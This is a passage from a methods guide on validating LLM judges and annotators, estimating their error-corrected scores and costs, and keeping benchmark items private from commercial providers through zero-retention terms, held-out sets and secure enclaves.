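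However, a model labelled a "judge model" is not necessarily accurate. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested three open 8-billion-parameter models on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B was right 76% of the time, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B 61%, and CLM-v0.1-8B, which was built for making decisions, 48%. Skywork is a reward model that scores each answer separately, so changing the order of the answers almost never changed its choice. Qwen3-8B changed its choice in 22% of cases when the order changed.

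Skywork also scored 88% on RewardBench 2, but Nandakishore had chosen it because it ranked first on that benchmark among models of its size, so JudgeBench is the fairer test. A reward model's score also has no fixed meaning for a single answer, so the pharmacy group could use the scores to decide which of two answers is better, but not whether one of them deserves a 2 under the rubric.

### Agreement with a commercial judge

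Many studies test an open-weight judge against a commercial one because that is cheaper than asking people. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this in *EXPERTLONGBENCH* for 11 kinds of professional writing, such as summaries of legal cases and clinical notes. For each item on an expert's checklist, their judge compares what the candidate answer and the reference contain. They replaced the usual judge, GPT-4o, with open-weight models and measured how closely the new scores followed GPT-4o's.

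Across the tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's. Smaller models had lower correlations, from 0.80 for Mistral Nemo to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B. Correlations were lowest on the two legal tasks, which have the longest documents.

This supports using Qwen2.5-72B as a cheap substitute for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that either model grades as an expert would. Ruan and colleagues treated GPT-4o's scores as the truth and justified relying on it alone by its high agreement with Gemini 2.0 Flash, another commercial model. If GPT-4o and Qwen make the same mistakes, the correlation between their scores rises.

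The missing link can matter a lot. Let a be the correlation between the open judge and the commercial one, and b the correlation between the commercial judge and people. The correlation between the open judge and people can then lie anywhere in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a is 0.88 and b is, say, 0.80, the range is 0.42 to 0.99, so the open judge could be much worse than GPT-4o, or better. Correlation also doesn't measure strictness, because a judge that scored every answer 10 points lower than GPT-4o did would still have a correlation of 1 with it.

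### Open-weight and commercial annotators

For annotation, open-weight models caught up earlier. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2024) compared models on 11 labelling tasks using tweets and news articles. Llama 2 70B, the strongest open model tested, beat GPT-3.5 on five of them without extra training. After fine-tuning on human labels, the much smaller FLAN-T5 XL matched or beat an untuned GPT-3.5 on all but one task, though a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 still performed better.

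Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, found that a supervised classifier built on DistilBERT, a small older model, generally outperformed both ChatGPT and open-weight models at labelling tweets from American news outlets. GPT-4 matched the classifier at recognising political tweets. On the other task, identifying tweets that mention a person in connection with the story, GPT-4 found only about a tenth of them when given a generic prompt and no examples.

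The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the classifier learned from human labels on about 800 tweets per task, while the language models had a few examples at most. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues left out fine-tuning because many researchers can't do it. A small classifier is still worth trying for anyone who already has several hundred labelled texts, since it runs on ordinary hardware and doesn't expose any data.

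Fine-tuning an open-weight language model is another option. Carammia, Iacus and Porro (2024), in *Rethinking Scale*, report that small fine-tuned Llama models could match or beat GPT-4 on classification tasks that included sorting European Parliament questions by policy area. They suggest using commercial models to generate the training labels and having people reject the wrong ones. This saves work, but it requires sending the training texts to a provider.

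In the broadest recent comparison, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had seven open-weight models, six commercial models and three people label 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, using the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of coders. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the human coders averaged 0.28 with one another, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that open models perform comparably to the best commercial ones.

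The human standard was low because the three coders, the authors themselves, had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult texts. Inconsistent human labels make good and mediocre annotators look more alike, so a better-trained team might have found a larger gap between them. But nothing in these results suggests that using a commercial annotator is worth exposing confidential texts.

Choosing among open-weight models may matter more. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on four political science tasks, and a different model did best on each. The models' average F1 scores differed by more than 0.15. GPT-OSS 20B, the smallest, tied with Qwen 3 32B for the best average, ahead of models with 70 billion parameters or more.

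### A validation procedure

Published comparisons can help a group choose two or three models to try. But as Stoltz and colleagues argue, researchers still need to validate a measure on the task itself, regardless of benchmark scores. The following procedure works for both commercial and open-weight evaluators.

1. Draw a random sample from the material the evaluator will actually grade or label. The evaluator must not have been trained on the human labels, which rules out most public datasets.
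2. Split the sample into a small development part and a larger test part.
3. Have at least two people label everything independently, without seeing the evaluator's output, and then settle their disagreements.
4. Use the development part to improve the instructions, then freeze the prompt, the model version and the settings.
5. Run the evaluator on the test part once, and calculate its agreement with people and kappa, with a confidence interval.
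6. Look at the errors separately for each important subgroup, such as each tested model, topic or language.
7. Correct the final estimates for the errors found in the test part.

Unclear instructions can make an evaluator look worse than it is. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complex.

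Freezing the prompt matters because small changes to it can have large effects. When McLaren and colleagues added a line telling the model that it was an expert political scientist, Llama 3.1's F1 score on one task fell from 0.57 to 0.23. If a researcher tries 20 prompts and reports the best one, its score partly reflects luck unless it is measured on texts that weren't used to choose the prompt.

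### Working through an example

Suppose two pharmacists grade 500 answers, each to a different question, with 50 answers from each of the ten tested models. They use 100 for development and keep 400 for the test. To keep the arithmetic simple, the group counts a grade of 2 or 3 as a pass.

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists pass it | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Pharmacists fail it | 32 | 128 | 160 |
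| Total | 248 | 152 | 400 |

The judge agrees with the pharmacists on 344 of 400 answers, or 86%. Chance agreement is the probability that both would pass an answer if their decisions were unrelated, plus the probability that both would fail it:

0.60 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.38 = 0.524

Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524), or 0.71. Its standard error is approximately:

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 400) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.036

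The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.63 to 0.78. With only 100 answers, it would have run from about 0.56 to 0.85, a range that covers both a mediocre judge and a very good one. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend labelling 100 to 250 texts by hand, which is enough to reject a poor evaluator but not to choose between two decent ones.

The group should report the 86% as well as kappa, because kappa falls when one label is rare. In four of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of texts belonged to the category of interest. The human coders in those studies agreed on more than 85% of the texts, yet their alpha was below 0.45. For the full scale from 0 to 3, a weighted kappa is better, because it penalizes a judge more for giving 0 instead of 3 than for giving 2 instead of 3.

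Whether 0.71 is good depends on how well the pharmacists agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which used a judge to detect undesirable behaviour in AI models' responses, found a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and individual people and 0.76 between pairs of people on 90 items. With so few items, the interval around the human figure is about 0.14 either way, so the judge could be as good as a person or noticeably worse.

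Comparing the judge with the pharmacists' settled grades, but the pharmacists only with each other, would make the judge look better than it is. Settled grades contain fewer individual mistakes, so they are easier to agree with. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that mismatched baselines like this can make judges look better than people on contested items. With a matched human baseline, people did better than the judges overall on all three of its benchmarks.

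### Correcting the scores

The table also shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes. It passes 90% of the answers that deserve to pass (its sensitivity) and fails 80% of those that deserve to fail (its specificity). If θ is the share of a model's answers that truly deserve to pass, the judge will pass this share:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts good answers that the judge passes, and the second counts bad answers that it passes by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, which gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a correction from 1978:

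θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The earlier correction for newspaper articles is the special case in which sensitivity and specificity are equal.

Suppose the judge passes 76% of model A's 2,000 answers and 69% of model B's. The corrected rates are (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 80% for A and (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 70% for B. The judge's mistakes shrank a 10-point difference to 7 points.

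The correction also shows how uncertain the estimate is. Model A's uncorrected rate has a margin of error of 1.9 points, which reflects only the sampling of the 2,000 answers. The corrected rate has a margin of 5.4 points, mostly because the group estimated the judge's sensitivity from just 240 answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Comparisons are less affected because the same errors apply to both models. The 10-point difference has a margin of about 4 points, so A is still clearly ahead.

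The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model, which is why the subgroups matter. Suppose the pharmacists failed 16 of the 40 test answers from model B, and the judge passed six of those 16. Its specificity for B would be 62.5% instead of 80%, and B's corrected pass rate would be 60% instead of 70%. This could easily happen if the judge were related to model B. But 16 answers are far too few to be sure, so the pharmacists should grade perhaps 100 more of B's answers before the group publishes either pass rate.

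*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two comments from reviews of the same scientific paper were similar, for 65,704 pairs. On human-labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% (from 70 pairs) and a specificity of 96.8% (from 94). The study used these figures to apply the correction to its results, but none of the labelled pairs consisted of two human-written comments. The study acknowledges that it assumed the same error rates for such pairs without testing this.

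The correction stops being useful when the judge is poor, because it divides any error in the observed pass rate by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example, that denominator is 0.7, so the error grows by a factor of about 1.4. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the denominator would be 0.2 and the error would grow by a factor of five. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) obtained confidence intervals nine times narrower by calibrating the judge's continuous scores instead. But that method was off by up to 0.14 when the share of good answers differed between the calibration sample and the test, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed close to the truth.

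A third method, PPI++, starts from the people's own pass rate and uses the judge only to refine it:

estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

The factor λ is chosen to reduce the variance. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, this requires human labels on each tested model's own answers, while the Rogan-Gladen correction can share one sample across models if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. The pharmacy group has ten models and 40 test answers from each, so sharing is attractive if the subgroup check finds no large differences.

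Some texts have no single correct label, so no correction can recover one. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when a dataset includes such texts. If 28% of the newspaper articles clearly oppose the tax and another 5% could reasonably go either way, the share that oppose it is between 28% and 33%. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed much more on texts that also divided people, so disagreement among several models can help find the articles a person should read.

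### What the running example costs

The pharmacy group's 20,000 judgments need 30 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices per million input tokens: $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $0.15 for GPT-oss 120B through a host. They leave out output prices because their judges wrote short verdicts. The pharmacy group's judgments include explanations, and if an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the output doubles the bill.

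The other figures in this calculation are assumptions, which a group should replace with its own quotes and measurements:

- Renting a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory costs $3 an hour. The weights of GPT-oss 120B take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so one such GPU can hold them.
- The GPU processes 2,000 tokens a second, counting input and output together, when it handles many requests at once. The 36 million tokens then take five hours.
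- Staff time costs $60 an hour. Setting up a commercial judge takes 4 hours, including reading the provider's terms. Setting up a local one takes 16 hours, plus 10 hours of GPU time for testing.

| Judge | Set-up | Each run of 36 million tokens | When the local judge becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $240 | $300 | Third run, after about 95 million tokens |
| GPT-5.4 | $240 | $150 | Sixth run, after about 200 million tokens |
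| GPT-oss 120B through a host | $240 | $9 | Never |
| GPT-oss 120B on a rented GPU | $990 | $15 | |

The two judges cost the same in total when the number of runs equals the difference in set-up cost divided by the difference in cost per run. For Claude Opus 4.6, this is $750 / $285, or 2.6 runs. For a single comparison of ten models, the commercial judge is cheaper by $465.

Renting a GPU to run GPT-oss 120B never saves money, because the host charges less per run. The same is likely true of other popular open-weight models, since hosts can share their hardware among many customers. A group that runs such a model itself pays several hundred dollars for privacy and control, which seems cheap for a benchmark that took months to write.

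Set-up time affects the cost comparison more than the GPU price does. If the laboratory already runs local models and needs only 4 hours for set-up, the local judge is cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 from the first run. If an inexperienced team needs 40 hours, the local judge becomes cheaper only on the eighth run.

The cost comparison also depends on how the group runs the judge. Processing one request at a time makes the grades more repeatable but wastes most of the GPU's capacity. At 50 output tokens a second, the 6 million output tokens would take 33 hours and cost $100, so the local judge's total cost would fall below that of Claude Opus 4.6 on the fourth run. If the group instead graded each of 12 rubric criteria separately, with requests of the same length, one run would cost $3,600 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $180 on the rented GPU, so the local judge would be cheaper from the first run.

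Batch discounts, or free tokens in exchange for the data, would lower the commercial price, but both weaken the protection of the benchmark.

Validation costs more than any of this. If each of the two pharmacists spends 3 minutes on each of the 500 answers, they need 50 hours in total, which costs $3,000 whichever kind of judge the group uses. Testing a second judge on the same sample costs almost nothing extra, so it makes sense to test a local candidate even if the group expects to choose a commercial one. Having one pharmacist grade all 20,000 answers would take 1,000 hours and cost $60,000.

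Annotation can be cheaper still, because the output is often a single word. Most of the input may be the same instructions repeated with every text. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) attributes the waste to classifying one text at a time. With instructions of 1,200 tokens, classifying 50,000 texts of 300 tokens each takes 75 million input tokens one at a time, but only 21 million in groups of ten. The other nine texts in a group could influence each label, so researchers who group texts this way should also validate the annotator on groups of ten.

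## Using a commercial model while limiting exposure

Some groups will still need a commercial model, most obviously those that want to test one.

A commercial judge is also justified if no open-weight judge passes validation. Suppose a commercial judge, as in the earlier example, passes 90% of the good answers and fails 80% of the bad ones, while the best local judge passes only 80% of the good answers and fails only 70% of the bad ones. With the local judge, the margin of error on model A's corrected pass rate would be about 9.5 points instead of 5.4. To get it back to 5.4, the pharmacists would have to grade roughly 2,300 answers instead of 400, which would take almost 190 extra hours. Before sending anything to the commercial judge, though, the group should try a clearer rubric and another local model, which would take much less time.

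Sending data to a provider does little harm if the questions and answers are already public, but a group should check which parts are. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for keeping benchmarks private, points out that some datasets sit in password-protected folders where automated web crawlers can't collect them. Sending such a dataset could expose it to a company that would otherwise never have collected it.

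### The safeguards and what each one trusts

The table runs roughly from the weakest safeguard to the strongest. A careful group will combine several.

| Safeguard | What the provider still receives | What the group has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Paid API with data sharing off | The whole prompt, which it usually stores for some weeks | The provider's promise not to train on stored data |
| Zero data retention | The whole prompt, during processing | The provider's deletion, and its handling of exceptions |
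| Negotiated contract | The whole prompt | The provider's compliance, which the group can rarely check |
| Sending only a sample | Everything about the sampled items | The provider, but only for those items |
| Grading a commercial model's answers locally | The questions | The provider, but only for the questions |
| Keeping a part that nobody sends | Nothing from that part | The group's own security |
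| Retiring items after use | Whatever the group has already sent | Later users, who must not reuse the items |

Details of an account's setup can make sharing settings and zero retention ineffective. Until September 2026, for example, Anthropic did not offer zero retention in any workspace with access to its strongest models. A group that relies on zero retention should therefore run its evaluations in a separate workspace and confirm the setting there.

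A negotiated contract is most useful for closing gaps in the standard terms. It should forbid the provider from training on the items or using scores on them to choose between versions of a model. Willing suggests asking whether the provider keeps metadata, telemetry (automatic usage reports) or safety signals, and who controls the encryption keys.

Sending a sample to a commercial judge keeps the remaining questions private only if the group samples whole questions rather than individual answers. If the pharmacy group sent a random 4,000 of its 20,000 answers, about 1,785 of its 2,000 questions would reach the provider, because each question has only about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of having none of its ten answers drawn. If it drew 400 questions and sent all ten answers to each, it would get the same number of judgments and expose only those 400 questions. Sending only the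 answers that are hard for a local judge to grade may also expose most of the questions, because those answers may be spread across them.

The group can then use the commercial judge's grades to correct the local judge's pass rate. Suppose the local judge passes 70% of a model's 2,000 answers. On the 400 sampled questions, the local judge passes 68% of that model's answers and the commercial judge passes 64%. The corrected rate is 64 + (70 − 68), or 66%. This is the PPI++ formula from the previous section with λ set to 1 and the commercial judge's grades in place of human grades, so the commercial judge's mistakes carry over into the result.

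A group that grades locally doesn't have to share its reference answers or rubrics. If it uses a commercial judge, it can leave the reference answer out of the prompt, but it would then need to validate the judge again without the reference.

Running a commercial model on the customer's own premises could offer further protection. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a 2 December TechCrunch headline about AWS making Claude available this way for the first time. A group considering this would need to check whether the installation sends logs or safety data back to AWS or Anthropic.

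### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its puzzle tests by who may see the tasks. The numbers below are for ARC-AGI-2.

| Set | Who sees the tasks | Who takes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone |
| Semi-private, 120 tasks | The foundation, and providers while it tests their models | Mostly commercial models |
| Private, 120 tasks | A few trusted parties | Competition entries that run offline |

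Keeping the private set from providers rules out running commercial models on it. ARC Prize blocks internet access while it scores competition entries, so an entry can't call GPT or Claude. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry scored 91.25% on this set, up from 24.03% the year before. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 isn't directly comparable because it comes from the semi-private tasks.

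The ARC Prize Foundation takes several precautions beyond zero data retention for its semi-private set. It keeps web search off because a search could leak a task onto the web. It rarely verifies outside submissions that send tasks to an API it doesn't trust, and it audits the code of those it does verify to make sure they don't log sensitive information.

The foundation also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores. On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier, so models normally score higher on them. If the gap shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check becomes less reliable as scores approach 100%, because the gap then closes even without a leak. The strongest models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

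*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of Anthropic's retention rule, but offered to publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions. Since September, eligible customers have been able to use Fable 5 with zero retention under a temporary option described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

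The foundation probably ran those tests after the September change, but the listing gives only the model's release date, not the test date or retention terms. The foundation's policy requires zero retention, but that doesn't establish that these tests followed it. The same policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a run that cost $26,098.

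Keeping puzzles private also doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. The foundation's own report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could do this. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains on the correct reasoning. After training on millions of these puzzles, the model finds little that is new in the private ones.

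The foundation believes that something like this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 referred to the numbers 3 and 6 as green and magenta, following ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This suggests that the model's training included ARC data, but it isn't evidence of a leak from the semi-private set, because the public tasks use the same code.

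A private set therefore has to differ from the published examples to test whether a model can handle something new. Even then, the results can be hard to interpret, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. Claude Opus 5 raised the record on that test from 7.8% to 30.2%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved far less on Witness, another developer's private set of puzzle games. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, thought the pattern fitted training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results didn't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

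### Retiring items on a schedule

Models can saturate a benchmark before leakage becomes its main problem. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the strongest AI systems scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in one of the foundation's two test setups. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

The pharmacy group can't write a new benchmark every year, but it can use its existing one in stages. It could publish 200 items as examples and divide the other 1,800 at random into three blocks of 600. It would send one block to commercial models each year and then retire it, so the benchmark would last three years.

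Using fewer items makes scores less precise. For a model that scores 60%, the margin of error is 3.9 points with 600 items and 2.1 points with all 2,000. The group also needs to compare scores between years. Local models can answer every block without exposing any items, so the group can save a few open-weight models and use them to compare the blocks' difficulty. If these models average 62% on the first block and 58% on the second, the second is about 4 points harder for them.

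The group can publish a retired block's questions and answers so that other people can look for mistakes, but it should wait until everyone who uses the benchmark has stopped testing models on that block.

### Double-blind evaluation in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. In principle, it lets a company test its model on somebody else's questions without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

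The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's outputs, which its staff then evaluated. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the British government's institute had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

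The pilot ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. An enclave's processor creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Anyone reading the memory from outside would see only scrambled data.

Even with encryption, a program inside the enclave could copy the prompts and send them out, so the evaluator needs to know which programs are running. Attestation provides a signed list of them. As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The enclave puts these hashes in a report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.

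Before sending any prompts, the evaluator checks the signature and compares every hash with its expected value. The evaluator also supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report contains the enclave's public key, which the evaluator uses to set up the encrypted connection, so the prompts can't go to a different machine.

A matching hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that compiling the code always produces exactly the same file, anyone can read the code, compile it and check that the hashes match. The evaluator can also leave this to an auditor. Even one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substituted file.

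The model's owner and the evaluator then upload their own code, and the enclave runs it only after both have approved it. Either side's code may contain trade secrets, so each can hide some lines. A checking tool confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. None of the functions on the list can send data anywhere. The enclave then runs the test and releases the results to the parties both sides agreed on. Whoever rented the machine can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.

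### What the pilot still had to trust

An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI was trying to keep its prompts from Google, but had to rely partly on Google's assurance that the enclave was secure.

Two other protections were incomplete. Gemini depends on proprietary functions that Google's engineers could not replace within the project, so outsiders could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Trask and colleagues disclosed this to AVERI, which accepted the limitation. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system's builds because doing so requires private signing keys, although the source code is public and an outside party has validated the build process.

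Everyone also has to trust Intel and NVIDIA. If a chip's secret keys leaked, an attacker could forge a report. The lowest layers of software on the processor are closed, so nobody can rebuild them. This risk is more remote than a provider mishandling its logs, because these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target one benchmark.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing time below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA publication, not the pilot. They report no test scores. The larger burden was human work, mainly legal agreements and code review. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that ran on one GPU. The largest models would need many connected enclaves, which the project plans to try next.

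A commercial judge could run the same way, with the reference answers and rubrics inside the enclave, but only if the model's owner takes part. A government institute may be able to arrange that, while a university group with 2,000 pharmacy questions would probably have to wait until providers offer it as a standard service.

### The earlier TRUCE proposal

Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India built an open-source platform for private benchmarking in 2024. It supports five arrangements, which differ in whom the participants trust. They can trust the model's owner, as with the usual API, the benchmark's owner, who downloads an open model, or a third party that holds both the model and the test. They can also use an enclave or secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic protocol in which two machines exchange encrypted messages that reveal only the result.

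The table gives their measurements for Llama 2 7B on a test of 5,153 short texts, using H100 GPUs.

| Arrangement | Seconds per text | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Third party, no protection from the operator | 0.0530 | 25.5 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.0535 | 25.5 GB |
| Cryptographic protocol | 12.27 | About 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1%, which makes the figure of less than 5% plausible for language models of this size. It added 18% for BERT, a much smaller model. These percentages are rough because they are averages over only ten samples, and BERT took about a millisecond for each.

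The cryptographic protocol was about 230 times slower than an unprotected run. The timed texts had 100 tokens each, while a judgment in the running example has 1,800. If the time grew in proportion to length, 20,000 judgments would take about 51 days, compared with a little over five hours in the enclave. The protocol also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which commercial developers often keep secret and an enclave can hide. The fastest versions of the protocol assume that both sides follow the rules.

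Rajore and colleagues measured computing time but used only public models and datasets, so nothing confidential was at risk. The 2026 pilot involved real secrets and two organisations that had to agree on the code, but it provides no new figures on computing time. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that computing time is no obstacle to using enclaves. The remaining problem is getting a company to let outsiders check what its software does.

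Keeping a benchmark secret normally prevents outsiders from checking the quality of its questions, and *TRUCE* also addresses this problem. An auditor can inspect just 100 items picked at random. If fewer than 95% of the benchmark's items were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass would be at most 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each item, which fixes its content without revealing it, so the owner can't swap in better items later. The owner then reveals only the 100 items that the auditor picks.

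An enclave could then check that the items in the test match the ones the owner committed to. Without this step, a dishonest owner could show the auditor a good benchmark and test models on a bad one.

### Whether contracts are enough

Trask and colleagues doubt that contracts and zero logging alone can prevent accidental contamination. They cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. But those benchmarks were public mathematics tests, which could leak without anyone breaking a contract. Nothing Trask and colleagues cite shows that a provider trained on data it had promised not to use.

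Providers and some benchmark owners place more trust in agreements. A provider that broke its promise not to train on business customers' data would risk losing those customers. The ARC Prize Foundation also relies partly on commercial incentives, and accepts a commercial API for its verified leaderboard only if the API earns more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that customers of a large API will push the company to build a model that works well on more than benchmarks.

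The lack of known breaches is weak evidence, because outsiders would have trouble detecting one. The split-half test described earlier would usually miss items that entered general training data through a provider's logs. Terms can also change without a breach, as customers with zero retention found when Anthropic introduced Fable 5. A benchmark owner can respond by refusing to send more items, as the foundation did, but can't do much about those already sent.

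Contracts that forbid using the items for either training or model selection therefore seem good enough for items that a group will retire within about a year. If a reserve has to last several years, it's safer not to send the items. An enclave would be a reasonable exception if someone independent of the model's owner verified the attestation and could inspect all the code.

### What a paper should report

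Readers can judge the exposure only if a paper describes how the data reached each provider. It should report:

- **Model.** The exact version, its role (annotator, judge or tested model) and the settings, including any software around it. On the same semi-private tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and up to 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.
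- **Dates.** The first and last request, including trial runs. A model's release date is no substitute.
- **Access route.** The company that received the requests, the type of account and the endpoint. A cloud reseller counts as a separate recipient.
- **Data settings.** Whether sharing was off, how long the provider kept the data and which contract applied, with a saved copy of the terms.
- **Exposed items.** Which items went out, how often, and whether the prompts included reference answers, rubrics or human labels.

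For a run on the first block of the pharmacy benchmark, the record might look like this invented one:

```
Model          Claude Opus 4.8, used as judge
Dates          1 to 2 December 2026; prompt trials 28 November
Route          Anthropic API, single requests, no batches or files
Settings       zero retention agreement; web search off
Terms          copy saved 27 November 2026
Items sent     600 of 2,000; IDs in exposed-items.csv
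Parts sent     questions, candidate answers, references, rubrics
Times sent     10 per item; 5 items sent twice more in trials
Retirement     December 2027
```

The list of exposed items needs only ID numbers, so the group can publish it without revealing any questions. Anyone who later tests a new Claude model on the benchmark can then leave out those 600 items or report scores on them separately.
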